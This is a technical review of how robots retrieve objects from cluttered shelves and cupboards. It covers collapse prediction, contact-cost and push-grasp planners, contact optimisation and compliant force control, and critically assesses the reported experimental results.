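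A single view doesn't show how deep the boxes are, so the software runs the simulation ten times with different random depths, up to the depth of the shelf. In each run it pulls the chosen box forwards, as a suction gripper would, and adds small vibrations. If another box suddenly speeds up, the software counts a collapse.

The planner finds an order of removal by working backwards from the target:

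1. It simulates pulling out the target. If nothing collapses, the robot can go ahead.
2. If something does, the planner resets the scene and tries removing the first box that fell.
3. If that causes another collapse, it tries the first box that fell this time, and so on until it finds one that comes out safely.
4. It then tries the target again, and repeats the process if necessary.

Pathak and Muthusamy compared this planner with a simple rule of removing the highest box first until the robot reaches the target. They tested both on a real shelf, using a robot arm with a suction gripper.

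| Task | Planned by simulation | Highest box first |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box from an orderly stack | 43 seconds, 2 boxes removed | 88 seconds, 4 boxes removed |
| Take one box from a jumbled stack | 75 seconds, 3 boxes removed | Failed |
| Clear an orderly stack | 116 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Clear a jumbled stack | 110 seconds | Failed |

There is only one result for each condition, which is too few to support the claim that the simple rule "frequently fails" on jumbled stacks. A journal version with the same title (Pathak, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) still describes the real-world experiments as extensive.

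A larger test used 2,500 photographs. The simulation-based planner removed about 2.5 boxes per target, compared with about five for the simple rule, and its success rate was 43% to 61% higher, depending on the set of photographs. However, the software tested both plans in a simulation built from the same photograph, and the planner had already tried its moves in that simulation. The test therefore could not reveal errors in the simulation, such as incorrect friction or a missed hidden box.

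Those errors are likely, because the simulator gives every box the same friction coefficient, 0.75, and the same density, one kilogram per cubic metre. At that density, a 20-centimetre cube weighs 8 grams. The uniform density is a bigger problem than the low value, since making every box heavier increases the friction in proportion. In the simulator, an empty box weighs the same as a box of books of the same size, although the box of books could be an adequate counterweight when the empty one is not. Varying weight and friction between the ten runs, as the planner already does with depth, would at least show when the prediction depends on them.

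Simulation can also be used to build a support graph. A follow-up, *A Multi-Modal Interaction Framework for Efficient Human-Robot Collaborative Shelf Picking* (2025), simulates removals and draws an arrow between two boxes when taking one makes the other collapse. The robot uses the graph to plan the order in which it and a person should empty the shelf.

### When the simulated scene falls over by itself

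A more basic problem is that a simulated scene may collapse before the robot touches anything. If a small measurement error leaves a gap under one end of a spoon, the spoon drops when the simulation starts. If two objects overlap slightly, the simulator may push them apart.

*Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this is in 50 scenes, ranging from crowded tabletops to whole rooms, by comparing the outlines of the simulated objects with those in the original photograph. With one common way of rebuilding a scene, the overlap fell from 70% at the start to 21% after ten simulated seconds.

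The paper's own system, Support2Sim, first uses a vision-language model to identify which object rests on which. It then adjusts the objects' positions until those contacts hold under simulated gravity. The overlap started lower, at 53%, but was still 52% after ten seconds. The system preserved 325 of 373 intended contacts, compared with 273 for the best of the other methods.

However, the vision-language model supplied the list of intended contacts, so a contact that it overlooked didn't count as a mistake. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the system is highly sensitive to errors in this list. It also handles only rigid objects, and took an average of 6 to 19 minutes per scene, depending on the set of images. This is reasonable for preparing scenes for training robots, its intended use, but far too slow for a warehouse robot that handles hundreds of items an hour.

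### Networks that learn what will fall

Running the simulations in advance to train a network avoids the delay. In *Learning Vision-Based Physics Intuition Models for Non-Disruptive Object Extraction* (2020), Ahuja, Admoni and Steinfeld trained a network on simulated images of blocks. The network takes an image of the scene and a mask marking one block, and estimates the probability that everything else will stay still if that block is removed.

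The training scenes included small piles of two to five blocks, and towers from Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. On new simulated scenes, the network's accuracy for Jenga blocks was 94.8% with several camera views and 86.2% with one. For blocks in piles, it was 70.9% and 68.6%. These figures give equal weight to safe and unsafe blocks, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the gap between towers and piles probably arises because a Jenga tower repeats the same pattern in every row, while each pile is different.

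A second version of the network covered five directions of removal: up, forwards, backwards, left and right. Its average accuracy was about 90% for the towers and 83% for the piles. For lifting blocks straight up from a pile, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The training data contained almost no cases in which an upward lift went wrong, so the network had little to learn from. A robot that relied on it would get no warning in the rare cases where lifting is dangerous.

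Accuracy fell to 74.1% on real photographs of nine Jenga towers and to 67.9% on real photographs of nine piles. The network sometimes mistook shadows for blocks, and it often failed on blocks that leaned against each other, which were rare in its training data. Ahuja and colleagues did not have a robot remove the blocks in these tests. They suggest using the network to narrow down the candidates, which the robot could then check by touch.

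*Learning-based Object Manipulation with Collapse Prediction in Clutter* (Motoda, 2023) uses a learned predictor to control a robot, building on *Bimanual Shelf Picking Planner Based on Collapse Prediction*. The network takes a depth image and a mask of the target, and produces a map of how likely each part of the scene is to fall. Motoda trained it on 50,000 simulated removals of boxes that were arranged in rows, stacked or dropped at random.

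To build a support graph, the software runs the network once for each object and draws arrows to the neighbours that the network predicts will fall. In 15 real scenes, 87% of the arrows were correct and the software found 93% of the real support relations. Kartmann and colleagues got similar results by fitting shapes, although on different scenes. The robot then works towards the target by removing objects that support nothing else. As it pulls each object, it stops repeatedly to take a new depth image. If the predicted risk has become too high, it lets go and makes a new plan.

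Motoda reports that 52 of 57 removals (91.2%) succeeded. An earlier method, which pulled the target straight out, succeeded in 85% of trials with three to five objects and 65% of trials with ten. Comparing these rates overstates the newer method's advantage, because it needed an average of 2.3 removals to reach a target and each one counted separately. It completed 20 of 25 retrievals (80%), the same rate as the earlier method's 64 of 80. The two sets of trials had different mixtures of small and large piles, so the newer method may still be better, but these results don't establish that.

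Motoda also gives a rule for using a second arm. If exactly one object depends on the target, one arm holds that object while the other takes the target. If several objects depend on it, the robot first removes all but one of them. On the shelf with the chopping board, the robot would remove the spice jar, then hold the board with one arm while taking the tin with the other.

Using two arms can save a lot of work. In one of Motoda's examples, a single arm would have to remove at least six objects before the target, while two arms would have to remove only one. The robot used the technique successfully on a stack and on a row of leaning boxes. But the objects are so close together that the arms can get in each other's way, a serious limitation in a cupboard that barely has room for one arm.

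### Finding the least disruptive way out

Clearing everything that rests on a target takes time, and each extra removal is another chance to drop something. In *SafePicking* (Wada, James and Davison, 2022), the robot instead removes a partly buried object in a single grasp, along a path that disturbs the pile as little as possible.

A network chooses the path one step at a time. At each step, the gripper can move by five centimetres or stay put along each of three axes, and rotate by 22.5 degrees or not about each of three more. That gives 3⁶, or 729, possible motions. The network estimates how much disturbance would follow from each of them, and the robot makes the best one. It learned these estimates by trial and error in simulation, where its reward was

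reward = −(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

Each *d* is the distance that one of the *n* non-target objects moves. The reward penalises both sliding, which spreads the pile out, and falling, which moves an object a long way and may knock others over. The penalty does not depend on what the objects are, so a towel that slides ten centimetres gets the same penalty as a wine glass that falls ten centimetres.

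Wada and colleagues tested the method on 600 simulated piles of household objects. The other objects moved 20% less in total than when the robot lifted the target straight up, and 11% less than with a standard planner that searches for a collision-free path. The standard planner does well when such a path exists, but otherwise it can fall back on a crude motion that drags other objects along.

Wada and colleagues compared two versions of their network on a real robot in 20 piles. The version that received each object's estimated position as well as a depth image disturbed 2.1 litres of the pile on average, compared with 3.2 litres for the version that received only the depth image. This improvement is useful but modest, and the piles still moved a good deal. Wada and colleagues did not compare either version with a simple upward lift on the real robot. The system also needs a three-dimensional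 model of each object, and they leave soft and high-friction objects to future work.

### What vision-language models and world models add

Vision-language models are trained on images of far more kinds of objects than any of these simulators contain, so they might judge unfamiliar scenes better. *Visual Jenga* (2025) tests whether software can tell from a single picture which of two objects to remove first. Its main test set has 668 pairs from photographs of rooms, but few of those show stacked or leaning objects, so the paper adds 40 difficult pairs from the internet. Software that does well on ordinary photographs may therefore still do poorly on a crowded cupboard.

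These models' confidence scores are also often too high. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Obstruction Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Grasping in Clutter*, Tran, Chu and colleagues (2026) use a model to judge whether each object blocks each of the others, then correct its confidence scores using labelled examples. With Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 14 percentage points. It fell to about 2 after they corrected the scores and added depth and shape information.

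The software then considers many possible graphs, weighted by probability, and leaves out any that contain a loop, such as one where a glass must be removed before a bowl and the bowl before the glass. If no action is likely enough to be right, the robot can decline to act. Leaving out loops improved results in scenes where the model's answers contradicted each other, but some loops are real. The tin and the chopping board hold each other in place, and this method cannot represent that.

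The robot succeeded in 35 of 45 real scenarios, including 10 of the 15 hardest, compared with 30 of 45 when it used Gemini alone and 28 with an earlier specialised model. Success meant removing the right obstacles and retrieving the target within a set number of actions, so a trial could count as a success even if a neighbouring object slid a few centimetres. Much of the benefit came from geometry. In simulated scenes, using depth and shape information alone identified the chain of obstacles more accurately than using any of the vision-language models alone.

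A world model is a network that predicts what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action. Such models can also help to veto unsafe actions. In *ForeSay*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether their predictions include small disturbances, using a simulated robot that had to place a held object in a basket without moving the basket or anything else. They counted a disturbance if another object moved by more than 10 millimetres or turned by more than 15 degrees.

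A robot that uses a world model usually chooses an action by scoring how closely each predicted outcome matches a picture of the goal. This model divides the image into 256 patches. The obstacles on the way to the basket covered only about seven of them, so knocking one over barely changed the score. With this scoring, 35.6% of placements were safe.

Xie and colleagues then translated the same predictions into a form that software can compare with text as well as images. With the same goal picture, the robot now placed 70.1% safely. It placed 84.1% safely when, instead of a goal picture, it used a sentence from a vision-language model describing the desired next scene, such as the held object being clear of its neighbours. The world model had already been predicting many of the disturbances, but the earlier scoring method had not picked them up.

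The gain from translation varied widely when Xie and colleagues retrained the component that does it. With the goal picture, three versions achieved between 137 and 202 safe placements in 264 trials, compared with 97 for the original scoring. Results with sentences were more consistent, at 203 to 214. Even in the best live run with sentences, the robot disturbed something or failed to finish in about one trial in six.

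## Planning a reach that pushes other objects aside

Somebody has to specify which objects the robot may touch and how far it may move them, because correctly predicting a movement does not establish whether it is acceptable. For example, a robot might correctly predict that reaching for a mug will slide the glass in front of it four centimetres to the left. Sliding a towel that far does no harm, but the glass could fall off the shelf.

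### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, so even a tiny saving in time makes it worthwhile. The paper calls this kind of damage a negative side effect.

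No designer can list every accident that a robot should be penalized for. A penalty for knocking over a vase would not stop the robot from short-circuiting an electrical socket or damaging a wall. For a kitchen cupboard, the list would have to cover glasses, plates, an open bag of flour and anything the owner buys later.

The designers could instead penalise every change to the room, measured from its state when the robot started. The robot would then resist changes it didn't cause. If a person took a glass from the cupboard while the robot was working, the robot could reduce its penalty by putting the glass back. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room with the state it would be in if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

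Clutter makes a general penalty even less suitable. If every route to the mug moves something, a large enough penalty makes staying still the best choice. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) concludes that a robot has to understand the value of everything around it, including things its reward does not cover. It also mentions simulated tests in which a safe robot should avoid changes it cannot undo. That rule is useful in a cupboard, where a robot can slide a towel back but cannot repair a broken glass.

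### Giving each object a contact cost

With LAPP, an earlier language-based planner, a person can tell the robot what it may touch, using instructions such as "can collide with toys". *IMPACT* removes the need for an instruction by using a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to score each object from 0 to 10, with higher scores for objects the robot should avoid touching. In one scene, a toy bear scored 3 and a wine glass scored 8. The planner may push objects that score 5 or less.

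Even a toy bear is dangerous to push if the wine glass is right behind it. For each point on the bear's edge, the software therefore samples several pushes with slightly different distances and angles, and checks where the bear would end up. An outcome in which the bear touches nothing gets a high safety score, and one in which it hits the glass gets a low score. The software averages these scores, giving more weight to likelier outcomes, and combines the average *s* with the object's own cost *c*:

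contact cost = α*c* + (1 − α)(10 − 10*s*)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the object's own cost matters. With α = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, pushing the bear has a cost of 1.5 if the space behind it is clear (*s* = 1). The cost rises to 5.5 if most pushes would drive the bear into the glass (*s* = 0.2).

A*, a standard search algorithm, then looks for the best sequence of moves, turns and pushes that reaches the target. After each push in the plan, it updates the position of the pushed object, so later steps take the new arrangement into account.

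In 20 simulated scenes, this planner succeeded in 73.75% of trials, compared with 28.75% for the best planner that tried to avoid all contact. Its success rate fell to 57.5% when the experimenters removed the information about push direction, and to 65% when they kept that information but gave every object a cost of zero. Checking where a pushed object would go therefore seems to have helped more than knowing what the object was.

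The definition of success was generous, however. A person chose one or two unsafe objects in each scene, and a trial could succeed if each moved less than 10 centimetres. The average movement was 2.5 centimetres, close to the 3.5 that would push a typical glass off the front of a shelf. The grading also relied partly on the costs GPT-4o had assigned, so a mistaken cost could distort both the plan and its assessment.

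On a real robot, the planner succeeded in 61% of trials. LAPP succeeded in 49% with objects from its training images and 40% with new ones. In one failure, the arm got stuck on the toy bear. In another, the gripper turned too late and hit a bottle. The robot does not correct its plan once it starts moving. The cost map also shows the scene only from above, so the planner cannot distinguish a low push that slides a glass from a high one that topples it.

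### Push-grasping

A push-grasp moves an open hand forwards so that the target slides between the fingers before they close. In the earliest version, the hand could touch only the target. *Physics-Based Grasp Planning Through Clutter* (Dogar, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012) described a version in which the hand could also push neighbouring objects aside during the same movement.

The hand moves slowly enough that friction stops an object almost as soon as the hand stops pushing it. Robotics researchers call this quasi-static pushing, and it makes an object's path much easier to calculate.

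An object usually turns as it slides unless the pushing force passes through its centre of mass. If the force passes at a distance *r* from the centre, the model that Dogar and colleagues use amounts to

*v* / ω = *c*² / *r*

Here *v* is the object's speed, ω is how fast it turns, and *c* is the largest turning effect that friction under the base can produce, divided by the largest sideways force it can produce. The object's weight and the shelf's friction coefficient cancel out of *c*, so the planner doesn't need either value.

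How an object's weight is spread over its base still affects how much it turns when pushed. If a mug's weight presses evenly over a round base seven centimetres across, a push that passes one centimetre from its centre turns it about 10.5 degrees for each centimetre it moves. If the mug rests on the rim of its base, as many do, it turns about 4.7 degrees. Over a ten-centimetre push, the difference could determine whether the handle hits the glass. Dogar and colleagues therefore calculated paths for two cases, one with the pressure near the centre of the base and one with it around the edge. *Push, Press, Slide* (2026) cites related work that calculates exact bounds on the motion of pulled objects when the pressure is unknown.

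Simulating these motions for every possible grasp would take too long while the robot waits. Dogar and colleagues did it in advance for each object in a database, with starting positions 5 millimetres and 10 degrees apart and pushes of up to 50 centimetres. The planner then tests a grasp by looking up the stored paths:

1. It chooses a direction of approach and backs the hand away from the target until the hand touches nothing.
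2. It looks up how far the hand must advance for the target's centre of mass to pass between the fingertips.
3. It rejects the grasp if the hand would hit a wall or another fixed obstacle on the way.
4. It looks up the path of every movable object that the hand would push, and rejects the grasp if any of them would touch another object or a wall.

In the last step, the planner rules out contact between objects because each stored path describes one object moving on its own. If the glass slid into the bowl, neither path would be correct. To allow for errors in the estimated positions, the planner also tests several possible positions for each object and accepts a grasp only if it works for all of them.

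Dogar and colleagues compared this planner, which can push neighbouring objects, with two others in 100 simulated scenes of six objects each. In the most crowded scenes, it was the only one that found any grasp. It took 0.14 seconds to check each grasp, compared with 0.03 for a planner that avoided all contact before closing the hand. But more of its candidate grasps were usable, so it found its first usable grasp in 0.62 seconds on average, compared with 2.44 for the other planner.

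A PR2 robot then carried out grasps in ten of these scenes, chosen from those within its reach, and all ten succeeded. On a real shelf, Dogar and colleagues show five scenes in which the robot retrieved the target and two in which the planner found no grasp. These seven scenes are examples, so they don't give a success rate. The planner failed once because the objects were already touching and once because there was no space behind the target. Both conditions are common in a full cupboard, and the planner would find no grasp for the mug pressed against a bowl.

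The planner also assumes that nothing topples, and the experiments used only objects that stayed upright. The robot pushes at a fixed height of nine centimetres, just above the 8.75-centimetre limit calculated earlier for pushing a typical drinking glass without toppling it. Dogar and colleagues suggest treating any object that might topple as a fixed obstacle, which would protect the glass but rule out more grasps.

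### Why contact is hard to optimise

If the planner must allow objects to push each other, it can no longer look up separate paths and has to work out the robot's motion and all the contacts together. The usual optimisation method works badly with contact. It starts with a rough plan, calculates how a small change would affect the result, and adjusts the plan in the direction that helps.

If a fingertip stops two millimetres short of a glass, moving it one millimetre further has no effect on the glass, so the optimiser's calculation does not favour moving closer. Once the finger touches the glass, the same small movement pushes the glass. The optimiser must also account for whether the surfaces at each possible contact are apart, touching without sliding, or sliding. With 16 possible contacts, that gives 3¹⁶ combinations, or about 43 million, at every moment of the plan.

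*Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022) deals with both problems by smoothing. In one version, the planner averages the result over many slightly different motions. Suppose the fingertip's position varies evenly by up to five millimetres either way. If the planner aims the fingertip two millimetres short of the glass, some of the variations reach it, and the glass moves 0.45 millimetres on average. If the planner aims one millimetre short, the average is 0.8 millimetres. The optimiser can use this increase to determine that moving forwards will push the glass.

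A second version builds the smoothing into the equations. Pang and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent for simple systems, but the second was faster in their tests. The tests took from three seconds for pushing an object across a surface to about two minutes for picking up a plate with a robot hand.

In a smoothed contact model, the robot can push objects without touching them, which blurs the difference between narrowly missing a glass beside its arm and hitting it. Pang and colleagues limit this problem by using the smoothed model only to choose the next motion, then calculating the result of that motion with an unsmoothed model.

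Two real robot arms rotated a bucket by 180 degrees by following one of these plans without any correction, and the bucket stayed close to its predicted path. Plans for lifting and turning objects in three dimensions did worse in a more detailed simulator, where small timing errors made the hand miss contacts and drop plates. Friction with the surface beneath a pushed bucket stops it, but a plate in a loose grip can keep moving. Pang and colleagues conclude that the robot needs feedback to stay on the plan.

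### Replanning during the push

An optimiser can also handle contact without smoothing it. Let φ be the gap between two surfaces and λ the force with which they press on each other. The optimiser requires

λ ≥ 0, φ ≥ 0 and λφ = 0

The gap between two objects, the contact force between them, or both must be zero, so there can be no force across a gap. This rule, called a complementarity constraint, covers both touching and not touching, so engineers don't have to specify in advance when each contact begins.

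In *Push Anything*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2025) use this rule to push objects across a table with a ball-shaped fingertip. Their solver alternates between two easier problems. It first finds a motion that obeys simplified equations of movement while partly ignoring the contact rule, then corrects each contact separately with a simple formula. It repeats both steps a few times to bring the two answers closer together. With four objects, the correction step took 0.007 milliseconds on average, compared with 44 milliseconds in the previous version.

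This speed lets the robot make a new plan roughly 9 to 15 times a second, using the latest camera estimate of where the objects are. If a block turns more than predicted, the next plan starts from its actual position. The software also considers several places where the finger could start pushing, so the robot can stop pushing an object and move round to its other side.

The robot succeeded in 98% of 928 trials, but three-quarters of those involved only one object. With four objects it succeeded in 50 of 63 trials, about 79%, and took more than five minutes on average. In every failure, an object ended up beyond the robot's reach. On a table this only ends the trial, but on a shelf the object might have fallen off the edge. Bui and colleagues gave every object the same mass in the model. In scenes with three or four objects, the planner looked only about half a second ahead, so it could react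 quickly but could not plan to clear one object before starting on another.

Other recent planners combine the same ideas differently. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) describes slightly loosening the complementarity constraint so that the robot can switch between sticking and sliding contact in real time. A 2026 optimiser also called *IMPACT*, unrelated to the planner that uses GPT-4o, plans the whole push first and replans only if the object strays too far. It reached the target position in all ten trials on a real robot, with one object.

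Replanning gets much slower as objects are added. In Liao, Holladay and colleagues' *LENS* (2026), the solver from Push Anything took about 1,000 seconds to complete a simulated task with six objects and more than 4,000 seconds with seven. LENS uses a language model to identify which objects matter, removes the others from the calculation, and can combine a pile into a single object. With LENS, tasks took about 40 to 135 seconds regardless of the number of objects.

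This saving makes the reach less safe, because the planner no longer predicts what will happen to a glass that LENS has removed from the contact calculation. The language model selects objects again if the robot runs out of time or reports an error, and Liao and colleagues suggest that these extra attempts corrected cases where the first selection left out an important contact. But a glass can fall over without delaying the task, and nothing would then prompt a new selection. Keeping fragile objects in the calculation would be safer, even when they seem irrelevant to the task.

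LENS can also paint over objects it classifies as irrelevant in the camera image given to a vision-language-action model. In simulated scenes with extra bowls, this raised the model's success rate from 50% to 69%, compared with 85% without the clutter. Liao and colleagues measured whether the robot finished the task, but a robot that finishes more often may still hit more objects, especially if the software has erased them from the image.

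### Allowing for uncertain friction

All these planners need an estimate of friction, and a plan that only just avoids slipping will fail if the estimate is slightly too high. A finger that slips off a box may hit the glass beside it.

Lee, Yang and Campolo (2026), in *Keeping Contact*, make the planner keep its forces a set distance from the point of slipping. If a finger presses on a surface with force *N* and pushes along it with force *T*, the margin is

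margin = (μ*N* − *T*) / √(1 + μ²)

Suppose the finger presses with 10 newtons and pushes sideways with 4, and the planner assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.5. The margin is 1 / 1.118, or about 0.9 newtons, so the finger will not slip if the force is off by up to that amount. If the force is exactly right, the finger will not slip even if the real friction coefficient is as low as 0.4. Pressing with 14 newtons would lower that limit to about 0.29, but pressing harder may damage a fragile object, so the planner also needs a limit on force.

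Lee and colleagues vary the margin with the force the task requires. They tested this with two arms that tilted a 1.9-kilogram box by pressing on it without gripping it. They report success even when the planner's model was wrong, for example when its friction value was 10% too high. The box stood alone, however, so the tests don't show how well the method works when neighbouring objects get in the way.

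Another approach is to limit the probability of slipping. If the friction coefficient is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a planner should assume about 0.42 to avoid slipping 95% of the time. *Chance-Constrained Optimization in Contact-Rich Systems for Robust Manipulation* (2022) applies probability limits to robots that handle objects.

These probability limits can keep a plan further from the slipping point, but *Mediating between Contact Feasibility and Robustness of Trajectory Optimization* (2021) points out that they cannot make a complementarity constraint more cautious. That constraint allows a contact force only when the gap is exactly zero, which leaves no room for a margin. A probability limit can only loosen it, for example by allowing a small force across a small gap. The planner may then cope better with an uncertain position, but the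 plan is less faithful to the physics.

### One plan and many small corrections

A robot must see the objects to replan frequently, but its arm often hides them while it pushes. The robot can withdraw its arm to look again, but this takes time. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise called TRACE, in which the robot makes one plan and a learned policy corrects it along the way.

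The camera first photographs the whole scene, and software builds a simulated copy of it, called a digital twin. In this copy, a "teacher" policy, which always has the position of every object, clears a path to the target. TRACE records the predicted positions of the hand and the objects at each step.

A second policy, the "student", controls the real robot. It receives the next few steps of the plan, the positions of the objects still visible to the camera, and how long each of the others has been out of sight. It also has a memory of earlier steps. At each step it chooses one of 16 short movements, which may differ from the plan. For example, the student can push a block again if a push has turned it the wrong way.

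Boyalakuntla and colleagues first trained the student to copy the teacher. This worked in only 66.7% of simulated test scenes, because the student's mistakes led to arrangements that the teacher had never shown it. They then let the student act while the teacher labelled the best movement at each step. With the same number of labelled examples, success rose to 87.8%, and further rounds of training raised it to 90.7%.

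The simulated tests covered 511 scenes with 11 objects each. The experimenters shifted every object by up to 15 millimetres in each direction after making the plan, so the plan was always slightly wrong. The real tests used 20 scenes, with two trials of each method per scene. An out-of-workspace failure means an object left the work area, which was about 45 centimetres square in the simulation.

| Method | Simulated success | Simulated out-of-workspace failures | Real success | Real out-of-workspace failures | Average real time |
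|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 90.7% | 7.2% | 90.0% | 0% | 67.3 s |
| Original plan without corrections | 43.4% | 6.3% | 47.5% | 0% | 49.5 s |
| Teacher with a full view at every step | 96.7% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 0% | 192.7 s |
| PMBS, a planner that searches many simulated pushes | 88.1% | Not reported | 85.0% | 10.0% | 141.1 s |

Most of the gain came from the corrections, since following the same plan without them succeeded less than half the time. On the real robot, TRACE took about a third as long as the teacher, which had to withdraw the arm almost 17 times per trial to see the whole scene. PMBS withdrew it about four times but spent 125 seconds on setup and planning. The success rates of TRACE and the teacher on the real robot differ by two trials out of 40, so the evidence that TRACE is faster is much stronger than the evidence about which succeeds more often.

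In simulation, TRACE pushed an object out of the work area more than twice as often as the teacher did, and this accounted for most of its failures. These failures are more worrying for use on a shelf, where the object would fall. TRACE had no such failures in 40 real trials, but that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

The tests also used objects of known shape, spread across a flat surface and fully visible at the start. A trial counted as a success if the robot lifted the target and every object stayed inside the work area, no matter how far the others moved. To handle a cupboard of glasses, the teacher would need a reward that also penalised collisions between fragile objects, and the first photograph would have to show what was behind the mug.

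## Limiting force once the robot is touching things

No matter how good the plan is, a robot arm reaching into a full cupboard will touch some objects slightly earlier, later or farther to one side than expected. The damage then depends largely on how hard the arm pushes against them.

Many industrial arms use position control, in which the motors drive each joint towards a commanded angle and push harder if the arm falls short. This makes the arm accurate in open space, but Zhang and colleagues point out that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces.

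Such an arm behaves roughly like a very stiff spring between the hand's actual position and its commanded position. The force is the stiffness, in newtons per metre, multiplied by the distance between the two. If the software places the back wall of the cupboard one centimetre too far away, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre presses on the wall with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack. At 500 newtons per metre, the same mistake produces 5 newtons.

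Impedance control lets engineers choose the stiffness in software. The controller makes the hand act as if a spring and a damper connected it to the commanded position:

*F* = *K*(*x*_d − *x*) + *B*(*v*_d − *v*)

Here *x*_d and *v*_d are the commanded position and speed, *x* and *v* are the actual ones, *K* is the stiffness and *B* is the damping. Suppose *K* = 500 newtons per metre and *B* = 50 newton-seconds per metre. If the hand is 1 centimetre short of a stationary goal and approaching it at 5 centimetres per second, it gets a push of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 newtons. The damping slows the hand as it arrives, so it doesn't overshoot and swing back.

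A soft arm is less precise. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, picking up a 350-gram mug makes the hand sag by about 7 millimetres unless the controller allows for the extra weight. Engineers can set a different stiffness for each direction, so an arm can be stiff vertically to carry the mug and soft sideways in case it bumps into a glass.

### Impedance, admittance and hybrid control

An impedance controller measures motion and commands force, so it needs motors that accept force or torque commands. Many industrial arms accept only position commands. Robotics course slides from Aalto University describe the reverse method for these arms, called admittance control. A sensor measures the force on the hand, and software calculates how an imaginary mass on a spring and damper would move under that force. The arm then makes that movement. If someone pushes on the hand with 5 newtons and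 the imaginary spring has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the hand gives way by one centimetre.

In *Unified Impedance and Admittance Control*, Ott, Mukherjee and Nakamura describe the two methods as different ways to achieve the same goal, with complementary strengths. Impedance control is usually more stable against stiff surfaces. An admittance controller can bounce off a shelf wall because a tiny movement greatly changes the measured force and the correction arrives slightly late. Admittance control is usually more accurate in open space and against soft objects because gear friction disturbs it less. A cupboard may contain both folded towels and hard walls, which is a reason to combine the methods. Ott and colleagues built a controller that can switch between them or blend them, and tested it on a lightweight arm.

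Both methods set how the arm responds to contact, but neither targets a particular force. A robot that wipes a shelf might need to press down with exactly 5 newtons. It cannot control force in every direction, however, because that works only if the surroundings push back in every direction, as Fakhari (2024) notes in *Force and Impedance Control*. In open air, a hand commanded to press with 5 newtons meets no resistance and speeds up.

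*Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators* (Raibert and Craig, 1981) solves this by controlling force in some directions and position in the others. The wiping robot controls force downwards and position along the shelf. Amazon's Stow robot uses the same division when it sweeps items aside. Hybrid control suits tasks in which engineers know in advance where the surface will be. Impedance control is the better default for reaching through clutter, where an object may touch the arm from any side.

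### Why a soft arm can still hit hard

Low stiffness limits force only while the hand stays close to its commanded position. If a jammed glass stops the hand and the commanded position keeps moving, an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre pushes 5 newtons harder for every centimetre of added distance between them. At ten centimetres, it presses with 50 newtons. Engineers can prevent this by capping the distance between the hand's actual and commanded positions. A cap of one centimetre would limit the steady push from the arm's stiffness to 5 newtons.

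A cap does little about the first moment of a collision, when the arm's moving mass has to stop. If an arm with an effective mass *m* hits a fixed object at speed *v*, the peak force is approximately

*F* = *v*√(*mk*)

where *k* is the stiffness of the two surfaces where they meet, which has nothing to do with the stiffness set in software. Take an effective mass of 3 kilograms, a speed of 0.5 metres per second and a contact stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. The force peaks at about 194 newtons, only 12 milliseconds after contact. By then the arm has moved less than 4 millimetres, so a software spring of 500 newtons per metre has added about 2 newtons. Making that spring softer would barely help. Slowing the arm to 0.1 metres per second would reduce the peak to 39 newtons, and padding that made the contact ten times softer would reduce it to 61.

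Zhang and colleagues recommend separate limits on the size of a force, how fast it rises and its impulse (force multiplied by time). They also describe "energy tanks", which limit how much energy the controller can put into the robot's surroundings. This can stop a delayed or badly tuned controller from making the robot push harder and harder.

Compliance, or giving way under force, still helps in some collisions. In *SoftMimic* (2025), a humanoid robot running a compliant learned policy hit an obstacle with nearly half the force of one running a standard policy. Lifting a heavy box needs a stiffer arm than handing something to a person, and the paper leaves open how a robot should choose its stiffness for each task.

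Giving way is sometimes the wrong response to resistance. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) describes a robot that slides a metal bracket along a groove with high, uneven friction. A soft arm would stall, so the robot stiffens in the direction it intends to move and stays soft in the others. This makes sense in a groove, where friction is the only likely obstacle. In a cupboard, the resistance could just as well come from a bowl wedged against a wall, and the robot may not be able to tell the difference from force readings alone. A robot that stiffened there would need a firm upper limit on force.

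### What different sensors miss

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Force sensor in the wrist | Total force and torque on the hand | Contact on the forearm or elbow, and contacts that cancel out |
| Torque sensors in the joints | The combined effect of contacts along the arm | Light touches, and often where the contact is |
| Touch sensors on the fingertips | Pressure where the gripper holds an object | Contact on the back or sides of the hand, and on the arm |
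| Skin over the whole arm | Which part of the arm is touching something | Contact in gaps between pads, very light objects, and exact positions if the pads are large |

*Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing* gives the example of an arm wedged between two objects. If each presses on it with 20 newtons from opposite sides, the forces can cancel, and sensors in the joints detect nothing. These sensors also cannot distinguish a force spread over a wide area from the same force on one sharp edge, which is much more likely to cause damage.

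Touch sensing that covers more of the gripper helps a robot respond to surprises. In one *DexSkin* (2025) task, a robot had to turn a pen in its grip. When the experimenters disturbed it, only the policy with full data from a touch-sensitive skin recovered. The policy without touch data repeated the same motion regardless.

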